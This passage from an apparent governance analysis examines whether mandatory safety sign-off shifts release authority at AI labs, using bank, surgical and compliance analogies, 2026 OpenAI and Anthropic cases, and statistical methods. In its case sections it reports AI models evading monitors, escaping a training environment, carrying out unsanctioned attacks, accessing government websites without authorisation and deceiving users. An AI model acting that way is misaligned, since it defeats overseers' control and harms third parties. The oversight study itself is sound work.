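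I think this evidence favours the view that formal and informal authority strengthen each other, since the same list seems to have more effect where teams take it seriously.

 

A mandate reliably produces a record, but whether a real discussion takes place depends on the people involved. Surgery is also an easier setting than a contested release, because everyone in the operating theatre wants to avoid errors such as removing the wrong kidney. The checklist catches things people forget, and was never meant to overrule someone who wants to go ahead.

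### Chief risk officers and bank losses

Banks are closer to labs in this respect, because their lenders and traders earn money from risks that the risk office exists to limit. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) asked whether large US banks with stronger risk offices did better in the financial crisis.

They built an index from six facts about each bank. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with banking experience and whether the committee met more often than usual. They combined the six into one score using principal component analysis, a statistical method.

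Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on the worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

A bank with a senior, well-paid risk officer may be safer only because its cautious board also avoids reckless loans, in which case promoting the officer did nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as a culture that never changes. Their adjustment doesn't cover changes in culture, for instance when a new chief executive arrives, cuts risky lending and strengthens the risk office in the same year. The bias could also make risk officers look less effective than they are, if banks planning to take more risk hire stronger risk officers to manage it.

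The index also measures more than formal rank. A risk officer who earns $2 million under a chief executive who earns $10 million has a stronger claim to be heard than one who earns $300,000, but the pay probably reflects how much colleagues already listened. The modest lesson for a lab is that having the post was only one of the index's six components, and a safety signatory three levels below the head of product would score badly on most of the others.

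### The clearance of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had Critical hacking ability. It slowed work on the model, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The rule probably contributed to the slowdown, because OpenAI had decided how to respond to such a test result before anyone knew which model would produce it. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

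It is hard to establish who approved the release. The Safety and Security Committee has the final say on models such as Astra, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). But OpenAI did not mention the committee when it announced that the safeguards were sufficient, or in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day. We can therefore only infer from the committee's powers that it approved the release. It may have questioned the testers at length or only approved a summary.

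Whoever approved Astra also had no settled standard to apply, because OpenAI was devising the requirements while it worked to meet them. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the framework left the safeguards for Critical models to a future update, and that OpenAI rated Astra Critical before publishing that update.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This gave the company a strong reason to launch quickly. The model still came out some weeks late, and at first only a small group of testers, including the US government, got its most advanced hacking features. The delay and limited access could be a compromise between safety staff and executives, or could equally be what everyone wanted, since the small group included the likeliest buyers of those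 features. None of these accounts identifies an executive who pressed for an earlier or wider launch.

OpenAI disclosed at release that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. Its other results were reassuring. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Astra never went after forbidden targets, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, though it often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cited these results as a sign that models already on the market carried some risk. The results don't prove that the review was a mere formality, because careful reviewers can miss things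 too.

A compulsory check had a more visible effect inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that can block a model before staff use it, and says that OpenAI paused noncompliant work already under way until it met the new safeguards. However, OpenAI wrote the rule and judged compliance itself.

The committee has at least changed some release dates. Two of the delays that Zico Kolter described in his May testimony followed formal requests, and he said the committee had met no pushback. The dates and reasons are not public. Executives may have agreed because they respected the committee, or because it asked for delays only when the executives already had doubts.

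### Two pauses and a cancelled launch

Pausing training delays every release that depends on it, even though the pause isn't itself a release decision. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back certain larger runs until 28 August. Altman publicly presented the slowdown as keeping a promise to act when capabilities outran safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards were solid enough for it not to slow down.

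Less senior staff had earlier made the opposite choice. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a hacking evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and three days later the company resumed its hacking evaluations. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about any of this. The decision to continue probably mattered more than most launches, but it seems to have needed no sign-off.

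OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* links the pause to a separate escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September. In both accounts, the company was reacting to an incident, not a scheduled review. It is unclear who first proposed each pause or whether any executive resisted. OpenAI also kept control of when to resume, which is why House Democrats, writing to Altman in October, asked him to maintain the pause until independent oversight existed (Constantin).

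The decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of the model, comes closest to a refusal. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, by then head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Astra showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Beaumont attributed the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised.

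Testers also had doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but OpenAI launched it anyway. This time, the researchers had the model's poor scores on alignment tests as well as their own doubts. There had also been a summer of embarrassing incidents, and executives were publicly calling for a slower pace. Any of these could explain the different outcome.

The cancellation was expensive for OpenAI. It came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. But there is no public sign that anybody with the power to launch the model wanted to. It is also unclear who decided. If Jain could refuse on her own, she had a veto that the framework doesn't give her. If Altman decided on her advice, OpenAI was following its ordinary procedure, and another chief executive could have decided differently. The refusal also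 wasn't final, since OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

### Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its written rules by removing a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It argued that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on. That same year, its leaders restricted Mythos Preview after testers warned about it, although the policy did not require this.

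In June, Anthropic released a safer version of the model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it. Product managers are normally on the side of launching, so her remark suggests that the restriction had support on that side, though she may only have been explaining a decision that others had made. Either way, the case is poor evidence for compulsory sign-off, because the people who restricted the release were free not to, and would have done much the same without a signature.

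### A record with no refusals

Suppose a signatory has approved twelve releases in a row. This is certain to happen if she signs whatever arrives, but it is also quite likely if she reviews carefully and launch teams fix their models before submitting them. If one submission in 20 is still too dangerous and she catches every one, the chance of twelve straight approvals is 0.95¹², or about 54%. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should therefore raise the probability that she signs whatever arrives only from 50% to about 65%.

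If one submission in four were too dangerous to release, a careful signatory would approve twelve in a row only about 3% of the time. Given the same record, the undecided observer should then be about 97% sure that the review is a rubber stamp. How to interpret the record therefore depends on how many dangerous models reach the signatory, which outsiders rarely know. If launch teams fix their models because they fear refusal, she will refuse very few, and from outside the review will look much like a rubber stamp.

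Refusals are better evidence than approvals that sign-off changes releases, but only when somebody powerful wanted the model approved. If the chief executive had already decided against the model, a signatory who refuses it is only recording his decision, even though it will appear in the file as hers. GPT-6.1 may have been such a case, or OpenAI's safety staff may have prevailed over people who wanted an October launch.

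## How to tell whether release authority has moved

A board member who wants to know if a compulsory sign-off has changed who decides on releases needs a record of who decided before. Without one, they can't tell whether a lab that stops two launches a year under the new rule has become more cautious or much less so.

### A baseline from before the rule

An assessor should list every release from the year or two before the rule, including internal deployments, models that skipped review and launches the lab cancelled. For each one, she should find out who the launch side consulted, who objected, what the objectors wanted and what changed as a result. She also needs dates, because an objection that came after the decision can't have influenced it.

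Most of these releases will have been uncontroversial and will reveal little about who had authority. The assessor should therefore define a contested release in writing before she looks at any outcomes. It might be one that somebody responsible for safety asked the lab to delay, restrict or cancel while somebody with the power to launch wanted to go ahead. She also has to decide what counts as a change. A two-week delay or a smaller group of users should count, but a reworded announcement shouldn't. Ideally, two people classify the cases separately and then compare answers.

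Memory is a weak source for who decided on a release, because many people remember having had doubts after a launch goes badly. The assessor should turn to dated documents first and interviews second, and should interview the launch side and the objectors separately. If both sides name the same person as the one who decided, she can be fairly confident that they are right.

The best time to do this is before the lab announces the rule. Once it is announced, launch teams may rush models out under the old procedure, or staff may start to act as if the new one already applied. An assessor who arrives late can still reconstruct the earlier period from documents, but she should treat the months between the announcement and the rule taking effect as a separate period.

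Events other than a new rule can change a lab's behaviour. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have become more careful under any rules. Tracking releases that the new rule doesn't cover, such as small updates, can partly separate these effects. If safety staff start winning more arguments about those releases too, the rule is probably not the main reason for the change.

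### Signs in the release records

Once the rule is in force, the release files may contain signs that the signatory isn't really deciding. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, but the assessor can usually check which explanation is correct.

| Sign | Why it is worrying | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab fixes the launch date before evaluations end | The results may come too late to matter | Customers need notice, and the lab moves the date if a test goes badly | How often a bad result has moved a date |
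| The signature is later than the launch | The signatory may be recording somebody else's decision | She approved by phone and signed the next day | Whether a dated message from her confirms it |
| The lab exempts a model from review | The launch side may have kept the decision away from her | The model barely differs from one she has approved | Who granted the exemption, and whether she knew |
| The lab narrows its definition of a new model | Fewer releases reach her | She was wasting her time on trivial updates | Which past releases would have escaped review |
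| The lab raises a danger threshold | A model that would have failed can now pass | Better tests showed that the old threshold was too strict | Whether the proposal came before or after a pending model's results |
| Signatories keep leaving | People who refuse may not last | Rival labs pay safety experts well | Whether departures follow refusals, and turnover in similar posts |

Businesses very often fix launch dates early, so an early date alone is weak evidence that release authority has moved. Suppose a lab set 20 launch dates before testing had finished, and testing then found a serious problem in five of those releases. If four of those five dates moved, setting them early did little harm. If none moved, the tests were probably not influencing the schedule.

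A claimed exemption needs a supporting document from the person said to have granted it. In the dispute over whether a model could skip OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, the company's general counsel and chief executive gave different accounts of what the lawyers had decided.

The direction of changes to thresholds and definitions can help show whether release authority has moved. A lab learning from better tests should sometimes find that its rules were too loose. If it has loosened its thresholds in all four revisions, each time shortly before a launch that needed the change, luck is a poor explanation. If loosening and tightening were equally likely, four loosenings in a row would happen only one time in 16. Several signs around one release are also more worrying than the same number spread over a year, because one person who badly wanted that launch could explain them all.

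### What prosecutors ask about compliance staff

US prosecutors have a similar problem when a company under investigation points to its compliance department. They use the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* when deciding whether to charge a company and how severely to penalise it. The guidance tells them to look beyond the written programme and ask how the company responded when compliance staff raised concerns, and whether any deals were "stopped, modified, or further scrutinized" as a result.

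A director can likewise ask which releases the safety office has stopped, changed or examined further, and what the concern was each time. A signatory who has worked at the lab for two years and can't name one may still be doing a good job, since teams may fix their models before she sees them. But she should then be able to name some of those fixes.

The guidance also includes questions about how compliance staff compare with other departments in rank, pay, resources and access to decision-makers, how often they leave, and whether senior managers sit in on their meetings with directors. A board can easily keep managers out of those meetings, and a signatory is unlikely to tell the safety committee that the chief executive pressured her if he is in the room.

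Stopping a launch that nobody wanted takes no authority, so the director should add one question to the prosecutors' list. For every release that the safety office stopped or changed, she should ask who wanted it to go ahead as planned, and check the answer with that person.

### A worked example with eight contested releases

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety staff contested eight releases in the year before sign-off became compulsory and eight in the year after.

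| | Contested releases | Changed | Unchanged | Share changed | Releases with a safety signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the rule | 8 | 5 | 3 | 63% | No signature required |
| Year after the rule | 8 | 2 | 6 | 25% | All |

The lab can truthfully tell its board that it has followed the new rule every time, even though safety staff used to win most of their disputes and now lose most of them.

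Chance could easily produce a fall this large, though. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, keeps the total fixed at seven changed releases out of 16 and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven between the two years if the rule had made no difference. There are 11,440 ways to choose seven releases from 16, and 3,600 of them put at least five of the seven in the same year. The two-sided p-value is 3,600 divided by 11,440, or about 0.31, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

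With only eight cases a year, almost no result would pass this test. If the lab had changed just one of the later eight releases, the p-value would still be about 0.12. It would fall below 0.05 only if the lab had changed none.

The same proportions would be more convincing with more cases. If the lab changed 10 of 16 contested releases before the rule and 4 of 16 after it, the p-value would be about 0.07. With 15 of 24 and 6 of 24, it would be about 0.02. An assessor planning a study needs more cases than this, because the observed counts will vary around the true rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 63% to 25%, she would need roughly 32 contested releases in each period. For a fall from 63% to 38%, she would need about 70.

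At eight cases a year, it takes eight years to collect 32 cases from before the rule and 32 from after it. Few labs will keep the same rules, leaders and kind of model for that long. A regulator could pool cases from several labs, provided she compares each lab with its own past. Otherwise, a lab with most of its cases from after the rule could distort the result.

A lab shouldn't present a p-value of 0.31 as showing that nothing has changed. Someone who began by treating every success rate as equally likely in each year should, after seeing these figures, be about 92% sure that the true rate has fallen. That is enough reason for a director to ask questions, but not to conclude that the rule caused the fall, because the objections in the second year may have been weaker.

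With so few cases, reading one file closely will often reveal more than the totals. Suppose the chief executive wanted a launch on Tuesday, the signatory refused, and the model came out three weeks later with a fix she had asked for. That case would show that she can stop something he wants, though she might not be able to stop something he wants more.

### Fewer objections

A change in the number of contested releases can mislead an assessor who looks only at how often safety staff win. Suppose safety staff contest eight releases in the first year and the lab changes five of them. In the second year they contest three, and the lab changes all three. Their success rate has risen from 63% to 100%, but the number of releases changed has fallen from five to three.

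This could be good news if launch teams now fix their models before anyone objects. But staff may be keeping quiet out of fear, or because they assume the safety office already knows.

To tell these apart, the assessor can compare the team's original plan for each launch with what the lab released. If teams are fixing problems early, their plans should include safeguards and delays that nobody had formally requested. She can also ask staff, in confidence, which releases worried them and whether they told anyone. If a tester privately doubted four launches but mentioned only one, that is a bad sign, however good the official figures look. When problems come to light after a release, the assessor can ask whether anyone at the lab knew about them beforehand.

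### Surveys of advice and influence

A survey can identify people who influence a release but don't appear in its files, such as a colleague the signatory calls before signing. The usual method is to give everyone a roster of colleagues and ask about each one, so that people don't forget somebody they rarely think about. At a lab, the assessor might ask, "Whose advice did you seek about this release?" and "Whose objection would have made you postpone it?" The second question comes closer to measuring release authority, since people often ignore advice they seek.

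In *Social Networks and Informal Power in Organizations*, Labun (2012) used rosters to study whom employees regarded as powerful at a German paper factory and a Dutch child-care organisation. In one child-care department with 33 employees in the survey, people who had frequent contact with many colleagues had a stronger reputation for power. More elaborate network measures, such as how often someone linked colleagues who were not otherwise connected, did not predict that reputation. Contacts are easy for an assessor to count, but the finding also suggests that people judge power partly by what they can see. A sociable researcher may therefore get more votes than a quiet one whose rare objections always succeed, so the assessor should check the survey against what happened in contested releases.

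Labun kept to small groups partly because long rosters tire people, who then give unreliable answers. A lab with thousands of employees would have to limit the survey to the few dozen people involved in releases, and would need nearly all of them to reply. If the product chief's staff don't answer, his influence will look smaller than it is.

The survey is most useful when the assessor repeats it. Suppose that before the rule, 18 of 30 people named a particular researcher as the person whose objection would postpone a launch, and only six do afterwards. If most of the others now name the signatory, authority has probably passed to the office. If they name the product chief as the one who decides whether to postpone, the safety network has probably lost that authority. If the researcher became the signatory, the survey can't show whether her authority comes from the post or from her personally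 until she leaves.

Survey answers also allow a comparison between influence and official rank. Liu and Moskvina, in *Hierarchies, Ties and Power in Organisational Networks*, built a mathematical model for this. A person's power in it depends on their connections and on how powerful those connections are:

pᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(α + βpⱼ)

Here pᵢ is person i's power, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the tie from i to j. A manager's tie to a subordinate has weight 1. Informal ties, and the subordinate's influence back on the manager, have a smaller weight κ. β sets how much the power of a person's connections matters, and α only sets the scale. In this model, an organisation is stable if everyone at a higher level has more power than everyone below.

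One model of power in organizations uses a parameter, κ, for how much informal ties are worth. In one example, an employee has no subordinates but has informal ties to nearly everyone. If κ is 0.5, her power is 1.44, almost as much as the top manager's 1.51. If κ is 0.1, hers is 0.48 and the top manager's is 2.22. The network is the same in both cases, so her apparent importance depends on the analyst's choice of κ. An assessor who uses such a model should report results for several values of κ. If a safety researcher has more power than her manager under all of them, the finding doesn't depend on a single assumed value.

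### Email and the language of deference

Message records have an advantage over surveys because people wrote them before anyone asked about influence. Much of the research uses emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails became public after a government investigation. *A Comprehensive Gold Standard for the Enron Organizational Hierarchy* (Agarwal, Omuya and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the ranks of 1,518 employees. In a pair of employees, the one with more email contacts was the senior one more than 80% of the time.

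The wording of messages also reflects rank. In *Phrases That Signal Workplace Hierarchy*, Eric Gilbert (2012) predicted with about 70% accuracy whether an Enron email was going to someone above the sender. "Thought you would" suggested a more senior recipient, while "let's discuss" suggested the opposite. In *Echoes of Power*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2012) studied a less conscious habit. People tend to echo small features of each other's speech, such as how often they use pronouns or articles, and they do so more when the other person has power over them. In arguments before the US Supreme Court, lawyers echoed the justices more than the justices echoed them.

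These accuracy figures are less useful to a lab than they seem. The Enron studies tested whether messages reveal official rank, which an assessor can read off the organisation chart. She is looking for cases where influence and rank differ, which those studies would count as errors. Forty people form 780 pairs, so a method with 80% accuracy would get 156 of them wrong. Some of those pairs might contain a junior researcher to whom everyone defers. Many others would be plain mistakes by the method, and the accuracy score doesn't show which are which.

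An assessor would probably do better to use messages to reconstruct particular decisions. For each contested release, the assessor can establish when the objection arrived, who wrote to whom over the next few days, and when people began to treat the matter as settled. If the launch team ordered the marketing material on Monday and the signatory didn't receive the test report until Thursday, she probably didn't make the decision. The assessor can often work this out from the times and recipients of messages, without reading their contents.

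Conversations in corridors leave no record, and people can use private phones. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists using non-approved communication channels as an example of misconduct. If people follow this rule, records should be fuller. But the rule also gives the company a reason to discipline an employee who raised a concern in a private chat, which may be where the informal safety network operates.

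### Privacy, retaliation and being watched

A map of who influences whom can endanger the people on it. Labun recounts a case from earlier research in which managers at an industrial plant fired an informal leader during cost-cutting. They had not realised how many workers owed that person their jobs, and shootings, bomb threats and leaks of confidential documents followed. A survey of influence among the workers could have shown the managers this risk, but at a lab, the same kind of survey could show an executive which researcher to get rid of before a difficult launch.

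For that reason, the lab's managers should not hold the raw data. An outside assessor can keep the names, report results by role and leave out any group so small that readers could guess who is in it. This is hard for signatories, because a lab may have only one. Message records need even more care, since they can reveal an illness, a job search or a complaint to a regulator. The assessor can limit the harm by collecting only messages about selected releases, for a fixed period, and deleting them afterwards.

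Staff also need a way to get help if their answers cause them trouble. OpenAI has had an anonymous reporting line since April 2024, and its policy recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. These protections are worth having, but anonymity offers little protection when only three people attended the meeting being reported. Some OpenAI employees may not trust any assurance from the company after the dismissals of October 2026, even if those were justified.

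People also behave differently when they know they are being measured. If a board announces that it will judge the safety office by how many releases it changes, executives can propose a launch date a week earlier than they intend and then agree to delay it. Staff can move sensitive conversations from messages to phone calls. An assessor can make this harder by sampling releases at random, collecting several kinds of evidence and starting with records from before anyone knew about the study. The study may also improve behavior, since an executive who expects a director to read the file may listen more carefully to objections, but that improvement may not last after the study ends.

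### The November 2026 embedded assessments

Outside assessors have rarely had the access this work requires. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which independent evaluators usually work in a lab's offices with access like an employee's. It dates the first such assessment of a frontier lab's internal systems to March 2026, when one person from METR spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its AI agents. Its suggested sources of evidence include interviews, questionnaires, meetings and messaging channels, which are also the best places to look for informal influence.

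On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which test how AI models behave, and with Goodfire, which studies their inner workings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise describes the access in its own pilot as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

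None of the four has the job of finding out who decides on releases. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo, for example, is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The pilots are also short for studying release decisions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. At a lab with eight contested releases a year, an assessor would expect to see two or three in four months and about one in six weeks. Still, anyone who later assesses release decisions may well inherit the terms OpenAI has agreed with these organisations.

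The terms on employee discussions would cause the most difficulty. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. So an engineer who wanted to report that a vice-president overrode the signatory would have to let the company know she was talking. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

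Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or may be describing a meeting she didn't attend. Apollo can often verify a test result by running the test again, but it can't rerun a conversation in which the chief executive told the signatory that he was counting on her. To publish evidence of informal pressure, Apollo would therefore often need confirmation from the company that had applied it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may at least report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

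OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. A later complaint suggests the scope of the work may have shrunk instead. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying that OpenAI had treated it as covering "one part of one model's training". The report is brief and gives no detailed reply from OpenAI.

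The arrangements for disputes are better. Under Transluce's terms, a disagreement about access or redactions goes first to its contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which will receive its complete findings without redactions. This gives part-time directors a source of information that doesn't pass through the chief executive. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar route and expect that the most serious unresolved concerns should eventually go to a government body. That last step would matter especially for release authority, because an assessor would need somewhere else to complain if they suspected that the committee was approving whatever executives had already decided.

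Publication has also become somewhat freer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), released a year earlier, includes contract excerpts that required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything and kept the contract terms confidential. Transluce now has editorial control over its report, and can explain the conditions it worked under, what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would learn least about the decisions that come before any release.

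Anthropic's stated terms are looser. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team in October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the company encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand, but METR may comment on whether those redactions were justified.

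In the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions affected them. Outsiders must then trust METR's judgement, which is reasonable for a technical question on which it has a long record. They would find it harder to trust a finding such as "executives settled this release before the review" without knowing which executives and how METR knew. A director who can read the full version is much better placed to judge such a finding.

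Regular audits may not show whether release authority has moved. Charnock and colleagues point to an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. In the worked example, the lab obtained a signature for every release, so an auditor who checked only for signatures would find nothing wrong.

### What each view predicts

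The three views of compulsory sign-off make different predictions about this evidence, at least when the people who hold them commit to specifics.

| Evidence | The decision moves into informal channels | Only a formal power secures authority | Formal and informal authority strengthen each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contested releases that safety staff get changed | Falls, or stays low | Rises, most of all for the launches executives value most | Rises where colleagues trust the signatory |
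| Whose objection or approval settles a launch, according to staff | Somebody on the launch side | The signatory, whoever holds the post | The signatory and the people she consults |
| Models classified as too minor to review | Increase | Stay about the same if the launch side can't change the rule | Stay about the same, because engineers tell the signatory about doubtful cases |
| A stranger replaces a trusted signatory | Little changes, because she wasn't deciding | Little changes, because the power belongs to the post | Safety staff win less often |

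The last two views are easiest to tell apart when a new signatory arrives, because under both, safety staff should do well while a respected person holds a strong post. If the newcomer's refusals hold as firmly as her predecessor's, the power probably belongs to the office. If engineers stop telling her things and her refusals begin to fail, much of the power belonged to her predecessor. One change of signatory proves little, because the newcomer may be worse at the job or may face an easier set of models. Rotating the post on a fixed schedule would provide more comparisons and prevent anyone from timing a replacement to suit a particular launch.

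Valuable launches are a better test than minor ones of whether safety staff need formal power. Informal influence may be enough to delay a minor product but fail when a delay would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If safety staff start to win some of those larger disputes only after they get a veto, the case for formal power becomes much stronger. If they still win only the small disputes they won before, the veto has added little.

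If informal hierarchy shrinks as formal hierarchy strengthens, staff should name particular people less often as the ones who settle launches, and both the product chief and the trusted researcher should lose personal influence. An advice survey could test this even if the share of contested releases that changed stayed the same.

Supporters of each view can also easily explain away a bad result. If safety staff win fewer disputes after the rule, people who favour formal powers can argue that the veto was never real, and people who think the two kinds of authority strengthen each other can argue that colleagues never trusted the signatory. Either could be right, so before the rule takes effect, the assessor should record whether the chief executive can overrule or dismiss the signatory, and how many engineers would bring her bad news. If she was secure in her post and well trusted, and contested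 releases still changed less often than before over enough cases, neither explanation would hold, and the result would be the best evidence for the displacement view.
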